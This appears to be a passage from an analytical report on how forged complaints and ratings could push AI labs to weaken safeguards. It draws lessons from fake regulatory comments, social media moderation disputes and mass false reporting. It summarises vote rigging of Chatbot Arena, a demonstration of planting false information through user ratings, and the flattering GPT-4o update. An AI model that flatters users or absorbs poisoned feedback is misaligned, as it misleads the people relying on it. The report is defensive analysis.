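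A forger's influence on a survey depends heavily on how the lab recruits respondents. An open link or a commercial panel lets a forger sign up repeatedly if the recruiter doesn't notice. If the lab instead picks 1,000 accounts at random from the million in our earlier example, and a forger controls 600 of the million, the sample will most likely include one of the forger's accounts or none. Westwood's AI respondent would seldom be invited to that survey, even if it could pass every question.

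### Votes and ratings

Some systems act on feedback without anyone reading it. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public website, compare two answers from unnamed AI models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change the rankings in an offline simulation of the site. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of new ones could raise a model's position.

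Neither team needed to outvote the honest users, because a few votes can decide which of two models with nearly equal scores ranks higher. A lab that loosens a safeguard as soon as complaints pass a fixed number has a similar weakness, because a forger needs only enough fake complaints to push the total past that number.

Huang and colleagues also worked with the site's developers on defences. The site already had limits on how fast people could vote and checks for bots and malicious users, and the developers were adding logins and more tests to tell people from machines. The researchers concluded that these measures would make an attack substantially more expensive. Min and colleagues also tried several defences, and thought the problem still needed work.

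Ratings can also change a model itself, because companies may use feedback from a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to train later versions. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) showed that a single user who could only write prompts and rate the answers could plant false information in a model that later trained on those ratings. The change also affected other users who had done nothing unusual. The same method could make a model write insecure code or repeat fake financial news. This was a laboratory demonstration, and a company that filters its ratings or limits the influence of each account should be harder to attack.

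### When honest ratings mislead

Feedback can mislead a company even if nobody is trying to manipulate it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that some users later campaigned to keep. The new version flattered people, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced a model's flattery partly to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had added as a new reward signal (a score that the model learns to increase during training). Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that the new signal, along with other changes, had weakened the one that had limited flattery. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results before the launch. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour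 felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of its launch checks tested specifically for flattery.

This was OpenAI's diagnosis after the event, not a controlled experiment, and the update combined several changes. The case is still more relevant to safeguards than the studies of forged votes, because user feedback helped change a product that hundreds of millions of people used. The trial did not protect against the error because it also measured whether users liked the answers.

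Ratings of refusals have a similar bias. Users are likely to press thumbs-down when a model refuses a harmless question, but also when it correctly refuses to help with something dangerous. If a lab trained its model on these ratings without checking the requests behind them, the model would learn to refuse less often in both cases.

Complaints that people read must pass through more steps before they lead a lab to loosen a safeguard. Someone has to believe them, decide that the safeguard is at fault and persuade colleagues to change it, perhaps despite the results of the lab's own tests. The experiments on readers cover only the beginning of this process. Kreps and Kriner counted replies rather than legislative votes, and Zerback and colleagues measured the opinions of people who did not set policy. These experiments show that recipients can be fooled, but not that policy would have changed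 as a result.

A lab could test the later steps on itself. With the staff's general consent, it could plant invented complaints among the real ones, as companies already do with fake phishing emails, and see which of the invented ones reviewers accept. It could also give two groups of reviewers the same logs and test results, add the invented complaints to only one group's files, and compare the changes each group recommends.

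## Forged comments in government consultations

Government agencies have received forged messages since before language models could write passable ones. Two American cases, from 2017 and 2025, are well documented. Both decisions went the way a paid campaign wanted, but it is unclear whether the campaign changed the outcome in either case.

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, was considering repealing its net neutrality rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) explains that these rules barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster speeds. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. After an investigation that ended in 2021, New York Attorney General Letitia James concluded that 18 million were fake, according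 to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

Fake comments came from both sides. The broadband industry's campaign produced about 8.5 million in favour of repeal, while a single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million against it. Fake comments against repeal outnumbered those in favour by roughly a million. With only about 4 million genuine comments in the docket, that gap was large enough to badly mislead anyone who judged public opinion by the totals.

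Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on its side of the campaign, according to NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021). That came to about 50 cents per fake comment. The money went to lead generators, which collect people's contact details for marketers. James said that such companies lured people to their websites with free offers and then used their identities to fabricate responses (WBFO, 2021). Some reused names they already held, and one took personal details from a data breach.

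Three of these companies, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million, made up of penalties and surrendered profits, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. The broadband companies paid nothing. James found no evidence that they had direct knowledge of the fraud and did not find that they had broken New York law, though Law&Crime quotes her office as saying their conduct "raises serious concerns". In Lyon and Maxwell's model of astroturfing, a sponsor who gets caught loses the favourable rule. Here the contractors were penalised instead, more than three years after the repeal.

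The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome. Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman at the time, already favoured repeal (Today's General Counsel, *AG Report*, 2021). The day before the vote, 18 state attorneys general asked the FCC to wait for investigations into the comments (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *18 Attorneys General Cite Huge Amount of Fake Comments*), but the FCC repealed the rules anyway.

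Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* quotes an internal planning document that said the comments would help provide "cover" for the repeal, which may have been the campaign's purpose. A forged campaign can provide cover even if it persuades nobody. Some staff at an AI lab may already want to loosen a safeguard, perhaps for good reasons, and many angry complaints would help them win the argument or defend the decision afterwards.

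### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. According to Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025), manufacturers would have had to meet targets for zero-emission sales, starting at 30% in 2027 and rising to 90% by 2036, or pay a surcharge on the excess gas appliances. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

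Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick for the campaign. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of SoCalGas, a gas utility that opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for it.

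Klink described the campaign as ordinary outreach that informed people about the cost of the rules and made it easy for them to object. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, 20,000 emails would be a response rate of about 4%, so the volume alone does not show that any were forged.

But some of the emails were odd. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that one thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his agency had written. Several came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names, which could be innocent, since an advocacy platform may send messages on behalf of its users. The district's staff also examined language patterns and metadata, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under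 Attack from AI*.

Staff then contacted 172 of the people named on the emails and asked whether they had sent a comment or authorised someone else to send one. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had written and three said they knew nothing about the letters. The district said five replies were too few to draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

Clevinger later denied that CiviClick had used AI in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. His denial leaves open whether the people named had agreed to write, since a company can misuse someone's name without AI, as the lead generators did in 2017.

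In February 2026, environmental and health groups called for a criminal investigation and published a tool that let residents check whether a comment had been sent in their name, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney*. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes a further request in March to the state attorney general and four district attorneys. Takemura reported that month that no formal investigation had begun, and nobody appears to have announced one since.

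### What five replies can show

Three people contacted in the check denied sending emails that carried their names, which is evidence of a problem. One or more of them may have been mistaken, since people can easily forget an online form they filled in months earlier. The check gives very little idea of how many of the 20,000 emails had the same problem.

Three out of five is 60%, but if the five people were a random sample of everyone named on the emails, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%. If the true share were 15%, three or more denials in five replies would happen about one time in 40, and if it were 95%, three or fewer would be about as rare. So about 3,000 to 19,000 emails could have been sent without the named person's knowledge.

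Even this range is too narrow, because only 2.9% of the people contacted replied. Of the 172, at least three would deny writing the comments and at least two would not, so the number of denials could be from 3 to 170. The people who replied may also differ from those who didn't. Someone whose name had been misused might be alarmed and answer at once, or might ignore a strange email about a rule they had never heard of.

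If people whose names were misused were six times as likely to reply as people who really wrote, misuse in only 20% of the emails would produce three denials for every two confirmations. If they were one-sixth as likely to reply, the same result would require misuse in 90% of the emails. The calculation also assumes that staff picked the 172 people at random. If staff started with the most suspicious emails, the result would overstate how common misuse was.

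Contacting more people would have narrowed the confidence interval, but the people who replied would have been just as likely to be unrepresentative. At the same response rate, the district would have needed to contact about 3,400 people to get 100 replies. If 60 of those 100 had denied writing the comments, the interval would have shrunk to about 50–70%.

It would be better to pick 100 names at random and follow up with each person by phone and post. If 80 people answered and 48 denied writing, the share of denials in that sample would be between 48% and 68%, whatever the other 20 would have said. Some uncertainty about the full 20,000 would remain, but far less than the district had.

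A much simpler check can be enough to find out whether any forgery has occurred. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, which were part of a campaign that involved CiviClick. Takemura recounts that the supposed senders had not written the emails and did not know what the commissioners were talking about.

### Did the emails decide the vote?

The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5, so two switched votes would have reversed the result. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick's platform had "made the ultimate difference". Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, since most agenda items attract fewer than ten comments. The district's spokeswoman could not say whether the emails had influenced the board.

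Klink had a commercial reason to take credit. The insiders' comparison with a normal agenda item is not very informative, because these rules were contentious long before the vote. The district, known as South Coast AQMD, has published a page of comment letters that lists 21 from 13 December 2024 alone, mostly from environmental and community groups. Later entries group other letters into batches, with about 850 marked as opposing the rules and about two dozen as supporting them. The page does not identify which of these came through CiviClick.

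The board was also under pressure from elsewhere. SoCalGas and its allies had campaigned against the rules, wrongly calling them a "ban" on gas appliances. Klink said almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. The US Attorney for the region, Bill Essayli, threatened to sue if the board restricted gas appliances, and a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings two years earlier. Three days after the vote, Legal Planet published an account of the defeat that blamed misleading claims by opponents and did not mention the emails.

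The reasons members gave fit several explanations. V. Manuel Perez cited the financial burden on homeowners and small businesses, according to his office's *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025). Patricia Lock Dawson wanted to leave the matter to the market. Carlos Rodriguez said some constituents were ready to run him out of town, but he could have learned of their anger from the emails, meetings or local officials. Some members may have voted no regardless, and others may not know what persuaded them.

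A rule's defeat after an email campaign does not show that the campaign caused it, partly because consultants choose which votes to campaign on. Suppose they take on only rules that already have a 60% chance of failing, and their emails have no effect. About 60 of every 100 campaigns would still end in victory, and the consultants could advertise all 60. Reporters are also more likely to investigate a flood of emails that preceded a surprising defeat than one that a board ignored.

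Better evidence would be a record of how each member planned to vote before the emails arrived, or a comparison with similar decisions that attracted no campaign. The San Francisco Bay Area has considered a similar rule, but it had a disputed email campaign too. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reported that a software company paid by the Bay Area Council, a business-backed advocacy group, had sent regulators there at least 85 letters about phasing out gas water heaters. Takemura cites a San Francisco Chronicle report in which ten people named on Bay Area opposition emails said they had never sent them.

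The regulator's staff recommended a one-year delay. Green also found that the oil company Chevron had given the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, but did not establish that the money paid for the letters. There were only 85 letters, so if they helped bring about the delay, it may have been because they asked for more study of the rule's economic effects, which a regulator can agree to without giving up the rule.

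Officials in Ohio and other places have also received large numbers of apparently fake comments against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

### How federal agencies respond to comments

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger set of decisions, so it gives a better idea of how regulators treat comments in general. Spangher, Peale and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 US federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. They first grouped near-identical comments so that a template letter with thousands of signatures would not dominate the analysis. They then used language models to extract the claims in the comments and match them to the parts of each rule that changed and to the agencies' published responses.

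Agencies often used what commenters wrote. When a comment concerned a provision that an agency later modified, the final rule adopted the comment's wording in 10.8% of cases and addressed its substance in different words in another 11.8%. For added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered in writing, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%.

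These figures show that agencies use comments, but not that more copies have more effect. The agencies may also have planned some of the changes before anyone suggested them. About 18% of all comments matched an agency response, while the share of comment groups that matched one ranged from 27% to 87% by agency. This suggests that agencies respond less to mass campaigns than to individual arguments, though much of the gap may come from the net neutrality docket, which supplied more than half of all comments.

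The FCC cited individual comments by number in that docket, which was unusual. Earlier work by Cassandra Handan-Nader, a member of the team, had found about 1,200 matches between comments and the FCC's responses. Spangher and colleagues found about nine times that number of additional matches. The total is still a tiny fraction of the more than 22 million comments, though some of the matched comments may represent thousands of copies.

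Federal agencies have a legal reason to behave this way. Courts have interpreted US administrative law as requiring them to address significant comments, so a new and serious argument can oblige an agency to respond even if only one person makes it, and extra copies of an old argument add little. ACUS's advice to agencies about duplicate comments fits this approach. The South Coast board is more exposed to pressure from numbers because its members are elected officials and appointees, some of whom answer to voters.

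Language models also seem better at producing many comments than at producing useful arguments. Spangher and colleagues asked models to comment on proposed rules and found that only 18–30% of their feedback aligned with points real people had raised. The models tended to criticise rules in general terms, without the evidence, technical detail and personal experience that people included, though a forger who knows the subject could add these.

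### An agency and a lab

California state senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced a bill in February 2026 that would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback. According to Clevinger, the bill would not have applied to the South Coast emails, and it would not have stopped the lead generators of 2017. It might also let an agency ignore a letter that a real resident had used a chatbot to write.

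Nader Afzalan, an academic who studies technology and community feedback, suggested asking commenters for a detail such as a ZIP code. This would put few people off, but a forger with a marketing database may well have the right ZIP code for every name. Stricter checks would put off more people. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, who wants the South Coast emails investigated, told Planning Magazine that new barriers would discourage people from taking part.

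An AI lab could check some complaints against its own records, which these agencies often can't do. The air district has no record that would confirm a resident's claim that she can't afford a heat pump, but a lab may be able to find the nursery worker's refused request in its logs. It can also contact her through her account instead of relying on a name typed into a form, although she may not reply. If the lab finds no record of a refusal, it has some evidence that the complaint is false, which the district could not have obtained by surveying senders.

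The lab also has more freedom in how it responds. According to Documenters, a group that covers local public meetings, the air district must consider public comments before making decisions that affect residents and businesses. A lab generally has no such duty towards complaints about its safeguards. It can set aside a suspicious batch of complaints while it checks them, but it can as easily ignore genuine ones, and the people who sent them may never find out.

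Reporters used public records requests to trace the air district emails to CiviClick, and advocates used the same records to build their search tool. An AI lab's complaints and usage logs, by contrast, are private, largely to protect its users, and the lab may not explain why it adjusted a classifier. If a forged campaign persuaded a lab to loosen a safeguard, outsiders would have little chance of finding out unless the lab or the forger told them.

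## Pressure on social media moderation

Social media companies have more in common with AI labs than regulators do. Both write their own rules, use automated classifiers to enforce them, and keep most of the evidence private. Removing a harmless post is much like a false refusal, and leaving up a harmful one is like a missed harm. For about ten years, American conservatives have complained that social media companies moderate them unfairly, and the companies have repeatedly changed their policies in response.

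Most of the complainants seem to have been real people who believed what they said, so the disputes aren't evidence of how well forged complaints work. The disputes are still useful because the companies had to respond to complaints whose truth was in doubt, often under pressure from powerful politicians.

### Trending Topics

In 2016 Facebook displayed a list of popular news subjects, called Trending Topics, that human curators selected. That May, the technology site Gizmodo reported claims by former curators that colleagues had kept conservative news off the list. Hot Air's *Former Facebook workers* (2016) quotes one of them, an anonymous conservative, who described starting shifts and finding that Mitt Romney, Glenn Beck or another popular conservative topic wasn't trending because a colleague either hadn't recognised it or seemed biased. The curator kept a log of the omissions and gave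 it to Gizmodo.

Few complaints have evidence as good as a log kept at the time by someone who worked on the list. But the log recorded one person's view of what should have trended, and it couldn't show whether curators left out liberal topics just as often.

A letter from John Thune, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, prompted Facebook to investigate alleged political bias in its Trending Topics, according to Fortune's *Facebook Says No Evidence of Political Bias In 'Trending Topics'* (2016). In *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics*, Facebook's general counsel, Stretch (2016), wrote that the allegations "troubled us deeply". The two-week investigation found no systematic bias, and Facebook could not substantiate any of the specific allegations. The main result, quoted by Talking Points Memo, was that curators had approved conservative and liberal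 topics at "virtually identical rates".

Stretch also conceded that Facebook could not rule out isolated improper actions or unintentional bias, as SiliconANGLE's *Facebook responds to bias allegations* (2016) reported. He further conceded that, until July 2015, Facebook's guidance to curators may sometimes have kept out popular topics that major news organisations hadn't covered, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations*. Guidance like that would work against any story that only smaller partisan sites had picked up, even though it doesn't mention politics.

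The equal approval rates don't quite settle the matter either. If the conservative topics were more popular on average, fair curators would have approved more of them.

Facebook changed the feature anyway. It stopped using a list of ten websites to help choose topics, wrote clearer guidelines, gave curators more training on avoiding political bias and tightened its review procedures. Later that year it dropped the human editors. *Is Silicon Valley Silencing Conservatives on Social Media?* (Nazaryan, 2018) describes this as a response to the outcry. The change was rushed and introduced a new kind of error. Within days, the feature promoted a false story that Fox News had dismissed its presenter Megyn Kelly.

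### An outside review and some private decisions

In May 2018, Facebook hired Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, and the law firm Covington & Burling to find out what conservatives objected to about the company. Their interim report of August 2019 drew on interviews with 133 lawmakers, groups and individuals. It sorted the interviewees' concerns into categories but did not test whether Facebook had treated conservatives worse than other people.

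One concern was specific enough to check. Facebook prohibited shocking images in advertisements, including pictures of medical tubes connected to a human body. The ban had blocked anti-abortion advertisements about babies who survived premature birth, so Facebook narrowed it to let them run. An AI lab would ideally treat a substantiated complaint the same way, by finding the rule that caused the false refusal and correcting it without weakening other safeguards.

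In 2020, The Washington Post reported that Joel Kaplan, a senior Facebook executive, had objected internally after the 2016 election to removing an entire group of pages that spread false news, because the removals would disproportionately affect conservatives. NBC News reported the same year that Facebook had relaxed its misinformation penalties for several prominent conservative pages. Both reports relied on insiders or leaked discussions, so they may not give the company's full reasons.

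If they are right, fear of complaints changed enforcement before anyone had complained about the decisions in question. An AI lab could hold back a safeguard for the same reason, and its complaint records would not show the pressure.

### Evidence of bias

The complaints had some basis in direct experience of moderation. *FTC Comments Accuse Big Tech of Widespread Censorship* (Stepman, 2025) reports that Ryan Hartwig, who moderated Facebook content for a contractor from 2018 to 2020, described a pattern of political censorship. Gary Franchi, who runs the Next News Network, said that an algorithm change in 2017 had cut the network's visibility by about 80%. But Hartwig could see only part of a very large system, and an algorithm change can hurt a publisher for reasons unrelated to its politics.

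*False Accusation* (Barrett and Sims, 2021), a report from New York University's Stern business school, concluded that no reliable evidence supported the claim of anti-conservative bias, and called the claim disinformation. The report pointed to the popularity of conservatives online. Donald Trump's Facebook page accounted for 87% of the 307 million likes, comments and shares that his and Joe Biden's pages attracted between 3 September and 3 November 2020.

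These figures make it hard to believe that Facebook was silencing Trump. They don't show how many people his page would have reached under different rules, so a milder form of suppression remains possible. Barrett and Sims also urged the platforms to release more data so that researchers could check whether content was being removed for ideological reasons. The request is sensible, but it suggests that outsiders did not yet have the data to rule out bias.

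Even so, in a 2020 Pew survey cited by Barrett and Sims, 90% of Republicans and people who leaned Republican thought it at least somewhat likely that social media companies intentionally censored political views they disliked. So did 59% of Democrats and people who leaned Democratic.

The best-known evidence of unequal treatment is that platforms suspend more conservatives. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a study in *Nature* that examined why. The researchers identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared hashtags about the US election in October 2020 and sampled 9,000 of them, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

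The two groups had also behaved differently. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, as did politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Seven other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023, showed a similar association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news.

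Suspension rates alone can't reveal bias. Suppose a platform suspends 160 of 1,000 Trump supporters and 40 of 1,000 Biden supporters. If 200 of the Trump supporters and 50 of the Biden supporters broke the rules, the platform suspended 80% of the rule-breakers on each side. If 100 of the Biden supporters broke the rules instead of 50, it suspended 80% of the rule-breakers among Trump supporters but only 40% among Biden supporters. The suspension rates are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires information about how users behaved.

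The *Nature* study supplies only some of that information. Sharing a link to a low-quality news site does not in itself break Twitter's rules, and Twitter may have suspended some of these people for other reasons. The researchers said that their analysis did not rule out bias and that their sample did not represent Americans in general. They claimed only that unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias, and that the same would hold if liberals were suspended more often.

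*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) tested whether the difference could be due to a left-leaning bias among the people who judge what counts as misinformation. It used data from Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users propose corrections to posts. X publishes a note only if users who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. Of the 19,569 notes that met this standard between January 2023 and June 2024, 69.8% concerned posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as concerned posts by Democrats. The paper found no sign that Republicans simply posted more.

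Volunteers still choose which posts to write notes about, and X can publish only the notes they propose. But 10.4% of the notes on Republican posts passed the test, compared with 6.8% of those on Democratic posts. If left-leaning volunteers had been targeting Republicans unfairly, the notes on Republican posts should have failed more often.

Complaint counts can be unreliable. In the same dataset, users proposed 1,011 notes on posts from Biden's account, and only 13 passed. A prominent person attracts objections whether or not their posts are misleading, and a controversial safeguard could too.

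### Meta changes course

Pressure on Facebook had sometimes favoured stricter rules. After the 2016 election, critics blamed the company for spreading false stories and giving Russian operatives a platform, and it responded by strengthening its moderation, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* (2025). By the end of 2024, Facebook's parent company, Meta, thought its moderation had gone too far. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that "too often harmless content gets taken down or restricted," in a post quoted by The National News Desk.

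In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its US fact-checking programme with a version of Community Notes. It would also use automated systems mainly to look for illegal and very harmful content, and would usually wait for someone to report less serious violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the error rate behind the decision. The company had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excluded action against large-scale spam.

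If that estimate is right, a great many complaints about wrongful removal were true, but it doesn't show that the mistakes fell mainly on conservatives. The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission and cited a report that some of the mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content.

The error rate also does not justify everything Meta did. Wrongful removals were a reason to restrict the automated systems but not to end fact-checking, because Meta's fact-checkers rated the accuracy of posts and did not remove them. The argument against the fact-checkers was that they were biased, and the Community Notes study gives some reason to doubt that.

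Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company had cut its enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% on a weekly basis. This does not by itself show that Meta judged posts more accurately, because a company can also reduce its mistakes by removing fewer posts. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta took down 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier.

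If one or two in ten of the 7.4 million removals were mistakes, Meta made at most about 1.5 million mistakes. Removals fell by 4 million, so even if Meta had stopped making mistakes entirely, it would also have made at least 2.5 million fewer removals of the kind it previously considered correct. This rough estimate assumes that people posted about as much hateful material as before and that the general error rate applied to removals of that material. Meta had also chosen to allow more speech, so it would not regard all of those posts as missed harms.

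Meta reported that violating content remained about as common as before in most categories, which counts in its favour. However, if Meta counted violations under its newer rules, the figures would exclude posts that those rules allow.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) published a global accuracy figure for the first time. More than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one in ten was wrong. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* puts wrongful removals that quarter at about 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. One in ten is at the better end of the December 2024 estimate, so the error rate may have barely improved, even though the number of wrongful removals had fallen sharply.

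These figures don't depend on who complains. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company has people check a sample of the items it has removed against its rules. Two people may check the same item, with a third to settle any disagreement. This gives a much better estimate of wrongful removals than counting angry users would. But Meta is reviewing its own decisions, and because the sample includes only removed posts, it can't show how many harmful posts Meta missed.

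Meta's moderation errors gave it a sound reason to change some of its practices, but they don't explain why it acted when it did. Trump, who had spent years accusing the platforms of censorship, was about to return to the presidency. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the recent elections as a cultural tipping point when he announced the changes. Kaplan, who had reportedly resisted removing the false-news pages years earlier, was by then in charge of Meta's global affairs. Politics probably influenced both the timing of the changes and how far they went.

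### The FTC asks for complaints

In February 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, asked the public for accounts of what its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called censorship by technology companies. In its press release, the FTC encouraged people to comment if platforms had "banned, shadow banned, demonetized, or otherwise censored" them. (Shadow banning means hiding people's posts from others without telling them.) Commissioner Melissa Holyoak told Deseret News (2025) that the comments would help the agency plan enforcement and inform Congress.

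Commenters on the inquiry did not have to prove their claims. DiResta, a critic of the inquiry who studies online platforms, noted in *A Comment on the Comment Call* that anyone whose Instagram account wasn't growing could blame a shadow ban. In 2018, owners of very small accounts had told DiResta that they must have been shadow banned because their friends didn't see all their posts. They were sincere, but feeds routinely leave posts out.

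Insisting on proof would have been unfair, though. In its notice, the FTC (2025) complained that platforms use opaque procedures and may tell people little about what they did wrong. Someone whose posts a platform has secretly hidden can hardly prove it. The platform has the evidence, so an investigator would need to compare the comments with the platform's records.

DiResta examined one well-known grievance, the claim that platforms had worked together to suppress the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. Meta banned the theory for about three months in 2021. YouTube had no policy on it, and neither Twitter nor TikTok had one that mentioned it specifically. People who complained that Meta had censored the theory were therefore right, but the written policies don't support the charge that the companies acted together, though they can't rule out private coordination.

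Axios (2025) reported that the FTC had received more than 2,600 comments by 19 May, two days before the deadline. The final total was above 3,000, including some from organisations that opposed the inquiry. Like a lab's complaint count, that total can't show how common the problem is, especially since the FTC had specifically invited comments from people who felt censored.

Insurance Journal's *FTC Probing YouTube Over Social Media Policies* (August 2026) reported that the FTC was in the final stages of preparing a possible lawsuit against YouTube. Investigators were examining whether the company had misled people about what they could post and then removed their content or suspended their accounts. The story relied on unnamed sources, some of whom said career staff had privately objected to filing the case. YouTube declined to comment. By early December 2026, the FTC had not announced a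 lawsuit.

The comments probably did not prompt the FTC's campaign, since Ferguson had called for such investigations before becoming chairman, when Republicans were still in the minority at the agency. The comments may have supplied examples or helped justify a case he already wanted to bring, much as the broadband industry hoped its campaign would provide "cover" for repealing net neutrality. *Fake News* (Lambert and Cooper, 2026) argues that the FTC's campaign is unjustified as policy and likely to fail in court. Still, a company that breaks its own published rules may have deceived its users, so the FTC could win a case without proving political bias.

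The number of complainants doesn't seem to have been decisive in any of these disputes. A few former curators were enough in 2016, and 3,000 comments are very few next to the 22 million in the net neutrality docket. The complaints had powerful supporters: a committee chairman in 2016, an incoming president in January 2025 and the head of a federal agency that year. But these cases may exaggerate how much power matters, because disputes involving powerful people get the most attention, while reporters seldom hear about it when a company quietly corrects a mistake for an ordinary user.

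This suggests that a forged campaign could be more dangerous to an AI lab if it persuades a politician or a large customer than if it doubles the number of complaints it sends. The politician might sincerely believe the false story, and the lab would then face a complainant who was both real and powerful. The lab would need to check the original story as carefully as if it had arrived by email.

### False reports

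The disputes described so far were about platforms that allegedly removed too much. In abusive mass reporting, people send a platform false complaints to make it remove more content, usually to silence somebody. This is the closest parallel on social media to forged complaints about AI safeguards, although those complaints aim to loosen restrictions.

In December 2021, Meta announced that it had taken down a network in Vietnam that targeted activists and other critics of the government. Its members filed hundreds or thousands of false complaints against some of their targets, mostly from authentic and duplicate accounts. Some also set up fake accounts that impersonated a target, then reported the real account as the impostor. A platform that only checked whether two accounts claimed to be the same person might have removed the real one.

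OpenAI's *Tort Report* (2024) described a later case in which a small number of ChatGPT accounts drafted short complaints, in English and Vietnamese, about posts by independent Vietnamese media on Facebook and YouTube. The users gave the model only the title and description of a video, so the complaints were generic and alleged violations without evidence. OpenAI found that every post it could identify was still online, and it gave the operation the lowest score on a six-point impact scale.

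This is only weak evidence that platforms can resist such complaints, because OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had submitted them. If someone did, the complaints may have been easy to reject because they were vague. A moderator can open the video and see whether it breaks the rules, however many people complain.

Repeated false reports can get an acceptable post removed even when moderators are usually right. Suppose a moderator wrongly removes an acceptable post 2% of the time. If 100 false reports each lead to an independent review, the chance that at least one moderator removes the post is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the platform groups the reports and reviews the post once, the chance is still 2%. Meta's decision in 2025 to rely more on user reports may therefore have made it more important to group them.

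A lab that reconsidered the same safeguard after every surge of complaints would have a similar problem. Even if its staff decided correctly nine times out of ten, a persistent forger would need only one mistake, especially if nobody reviewed the decision later. The lab could avoid this by reconsidering the safeguard only when complaints contain evidence it hasn't considered.

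## Fabricated complaints against AI companies

The closest documented case to a forged campaign about safeguards is the false story that ChatGPT had leaked its users' data, which likely inauthentic accounts on X began posting in late 2025. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the company called the allegations "entirely false". (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.)

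### How OpenAI connected the accounts

None of these accounts appeared to have posted text written by OpenAI's models, so the company couldn't match their posts to ChatGPT conversations. Instead, it used their behaviour on X to connect them to a group of ChatGPT users it had banned. Those users had been producing comments and cartoons against US tariffs and technology policy, and other likely inauthentic X accounts then posted them. The accounts complaining about ChatGPT repeatedly amplified those accounts, and some reposted a ChatGPT-written claim that US intelligence agencies had hacked mobile networks. On another occasion, accounts from both sets quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other.

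OpenAI checked all the accounts that had quoted that post, and every one appeared inauthentic. They were created in late 2025, had few or no followers, and had posted only a few times when the complaints appeared. X seems to have suspended them all independently of OpenAI's findings.

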